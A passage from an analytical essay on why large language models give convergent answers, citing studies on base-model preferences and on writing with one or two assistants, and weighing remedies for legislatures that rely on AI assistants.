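The models are similar partly because they were trained on much of the same text, but that text also contains many alternatives that they rarely use. Post-training is the commonly suspected reason they rarely use them.

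Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, think the cause lies before post-training. They worked with base models, which haven't had post-training. They trained a base version of Llama on about a thousand example exchanges, including 30 that showed it how to write a metaphor, none on the topics they planned to test. The model still used one metaphor clearly more often than any other for each of time, nostalgia, doubt and language, though not for hope.

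They then tried to change its favourites and found it easier to strengthen an existing preference through training than to create a new one. After they added one example calling time a sandwich, the model did not adopt the comparison and still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. They had to repeat the sandwich example five to seven times before the model adopted it. But a single example using the model's existing favourite made that favourite much more common, raising it to between 48% and 92% of answers depending on the topic.

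The base model's preferences also appeared without any extra training. When the researchers had it complete a sentence about time, its metaphors varied and included a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same sentence, it called time a river in 87% of the completions. Base models from two other developers most often called time a thief, but all three models most often called doubt a shadow and language a bridge.

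So a model learns many possible answers from the text, along with some idea of which one a helpful assistant would give, and post-training makes it act like that assistant. Parikh found a similar pattern in a model whose developer had published each stage of its training. The base version already tended to rank the usual answers highest. The share of the model's answers that matched other models' top answers rose from 23% to 54% after the first stage of post-training, and later stages changed little.

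Word frequency doesn't explain the models' most popular answers. The top answer was also the category's most common word in ordinary text in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is more common than "carrot", yet almost no model named it as a vegetable. Nobody seems to know exactly how models arrive at these answers.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that changes after the initial training may not be enough to restore variety. Their evidence comes mostly from metaphors and small models, and the census gives some reason for more hope. Two DeepSeek models descend from the same base, but one gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories and the other did so in only seven. The difference must come from what DeepSeek did after training the base, so a provider can apparently make its model much more varied.

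One model like the second might be more useful to a chamber than two predictable ones, because offices asking it the same question would get different answers. But some variety is just error, and a committee wants unusual objections only if they are also good. The most unusual model in the census, Microsoft's Phi-4, sometimes named things outside the category, such as "barometer" for a type of weather.

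### Two assistants at one desk

All of these studies tested models on their own. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, tested people using two assistants together. Online participants wrote two short essays, one argumentative and one creative. Some wrote alone, and others had either Claude or ChatGPT comment on their drafts. A third group had both assistants, each with a different job. For the argumentative essay, one raised counterarguments while the other looked at logic and evidence.

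The researchers had a model extract the main ideas from each essay and measured how similar those ideas were across writers. The results cover the 247 people who produced two usable essays.

| | No AI | One assistant | Two assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of ideas between writers | 0.735 | 0.748 | 0.737 |
| Essay quality on a five-point scale, compared with no AI | – | +0.33 | +0.23 |

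Writers with one assistant had slightly more similar ideas than people writing alone, and writers with two had about as much variety as people writing alone. This is weak evidence that several models would restore variety in a legislature. The difference between one assistant and two could be chance (*p* = 0.065). The number of models and their roles also changed together, so one model playing both roles might have worked just as well.

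The people with one assistant were randomly divided between Claude and ChatGPT, so as a group they resembled a chamber whose offices are split between two providers, though the paper doesn't point this out. Their ideas still became more alike. If the result for two assistants is real, a chamber would gain more variety by giving every office two assistants with different jobs than by splitting the offices between two products.

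Using several assistants would take more attention. People with two assistants were the most likely to feel overwhelmed or confused, and they found the help less useful than people with one did. One complained that suggestions kept popping up from ChatGPT and then from Claude. A press secretary with an hour to write a statement may well go back to using one assistant.

Even with one assistant, similarity rose only slightly, by 0.013. But the assistants only gave comments of 50 words or fewer and left the writing to the person, while some legislative offices have an assistant write the whole speech. The experiment may understate how similar those speeches become, and it can't show whether using a second assistant would make them more varied.

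### What each remedy fixes

Other remedies differ in how they affect sameness and provider power. The entries below are judgments, because legislatures have tried few of these remedies.

| Remedy | Effect on sameness | Effect on provider power | Cost and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split offices between two providers | Small improvement | The chamber can switch | Second contract and security review |
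| Two assistants in every office | Perhaps a larger improvement | Also makes omissions easier to spot | More reading; drafts may go to two companies |
| Ask for varied answers | More answers, often the same ones in each office | None | Almost free |
| Write a position before asking | Protects local and unusual reasons | Staff can notice a slant more easily | Staff time; no new security risk |
| Run an open-weight model in-house | None if everyone uses one model | Ends silent updates and remote shutdown | Computers and specialists; drafts stay inside |
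| Give each party an assistant | More variety between parties, probably less within them | Some power moves to party leaders | Several contracts; easier to separate secrets |

Asking for variety is the easiest option, and an office should do it. But in earlier tests, rewording requests produced only modest gains in distinct ideas, and if many offices ask for variety, they may all get the same alternatives. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, durian and rambutan together made up 78% of the answers. An office would do better to ask how a bill affects a specific port or hospital, because no other office is likely to send that request.

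Members can write down their own reasons for a position before the assistant has a chance to influence them. For example, an aide can list five objections to a bill, then ask the assistant what is missing. The list makes it easier to notice if the assistant leaves out the best objection. This practice requires no money or cooperation from the provider, but it is hardest for members without staff, who turned to an assistant because they had no time to write.

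**An in-house model** mainly reduces the provider's power. Once a parliament has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't alter that copy, switch it off or read what members type. Any slant from training remains, although the parliament could retrain the model. The parliament's administration then controls the system prompt and updates, so it needs supervision too. If every office uses the same copy, the answers they get will be as alike as before. The European Parliament's Hub offers three open-weight models, but that adds variety only if its users don't all pick the same one.

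Running models requires computers and people who can maintain them, and a small parliament may have neither. European public bodies are trying to share the burden. Politis' *Can the EU's Generative AI Drive Deliver Real Results?* describes a consortium that wants administrations to develop AI tools together in a "community kitchen", building on a Danish platform with more than 28,000 users. It argues that products such as ChatGPT and Copilot are expensive and poorly suited to European rules. National parliaments could join something similar, but if they all chose the same model, they would all have its blind spots.

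Party-owned assistants could make government and opposition sound more different, but legislators on each side might also start from different facts, which would make compromise harder. Variety within each party could fall if its leaders wrote the system prompt and discouraged awkward questions. If both parties built their assistants on Claude, Anthropic could still change both on the same day.

A chamber can get some of the benefit without giving parties their own assistants. If offices are split evenly and at random between two models, a bill's sponsor and its chief critic will use the same model about half the time. The chamber could instead have the critic's office, or the committee lawyers who review the bill, check it with whichever model the sponsor didn't use. This requires no third contract and uses the second model where a shared mistake would do the most damage.
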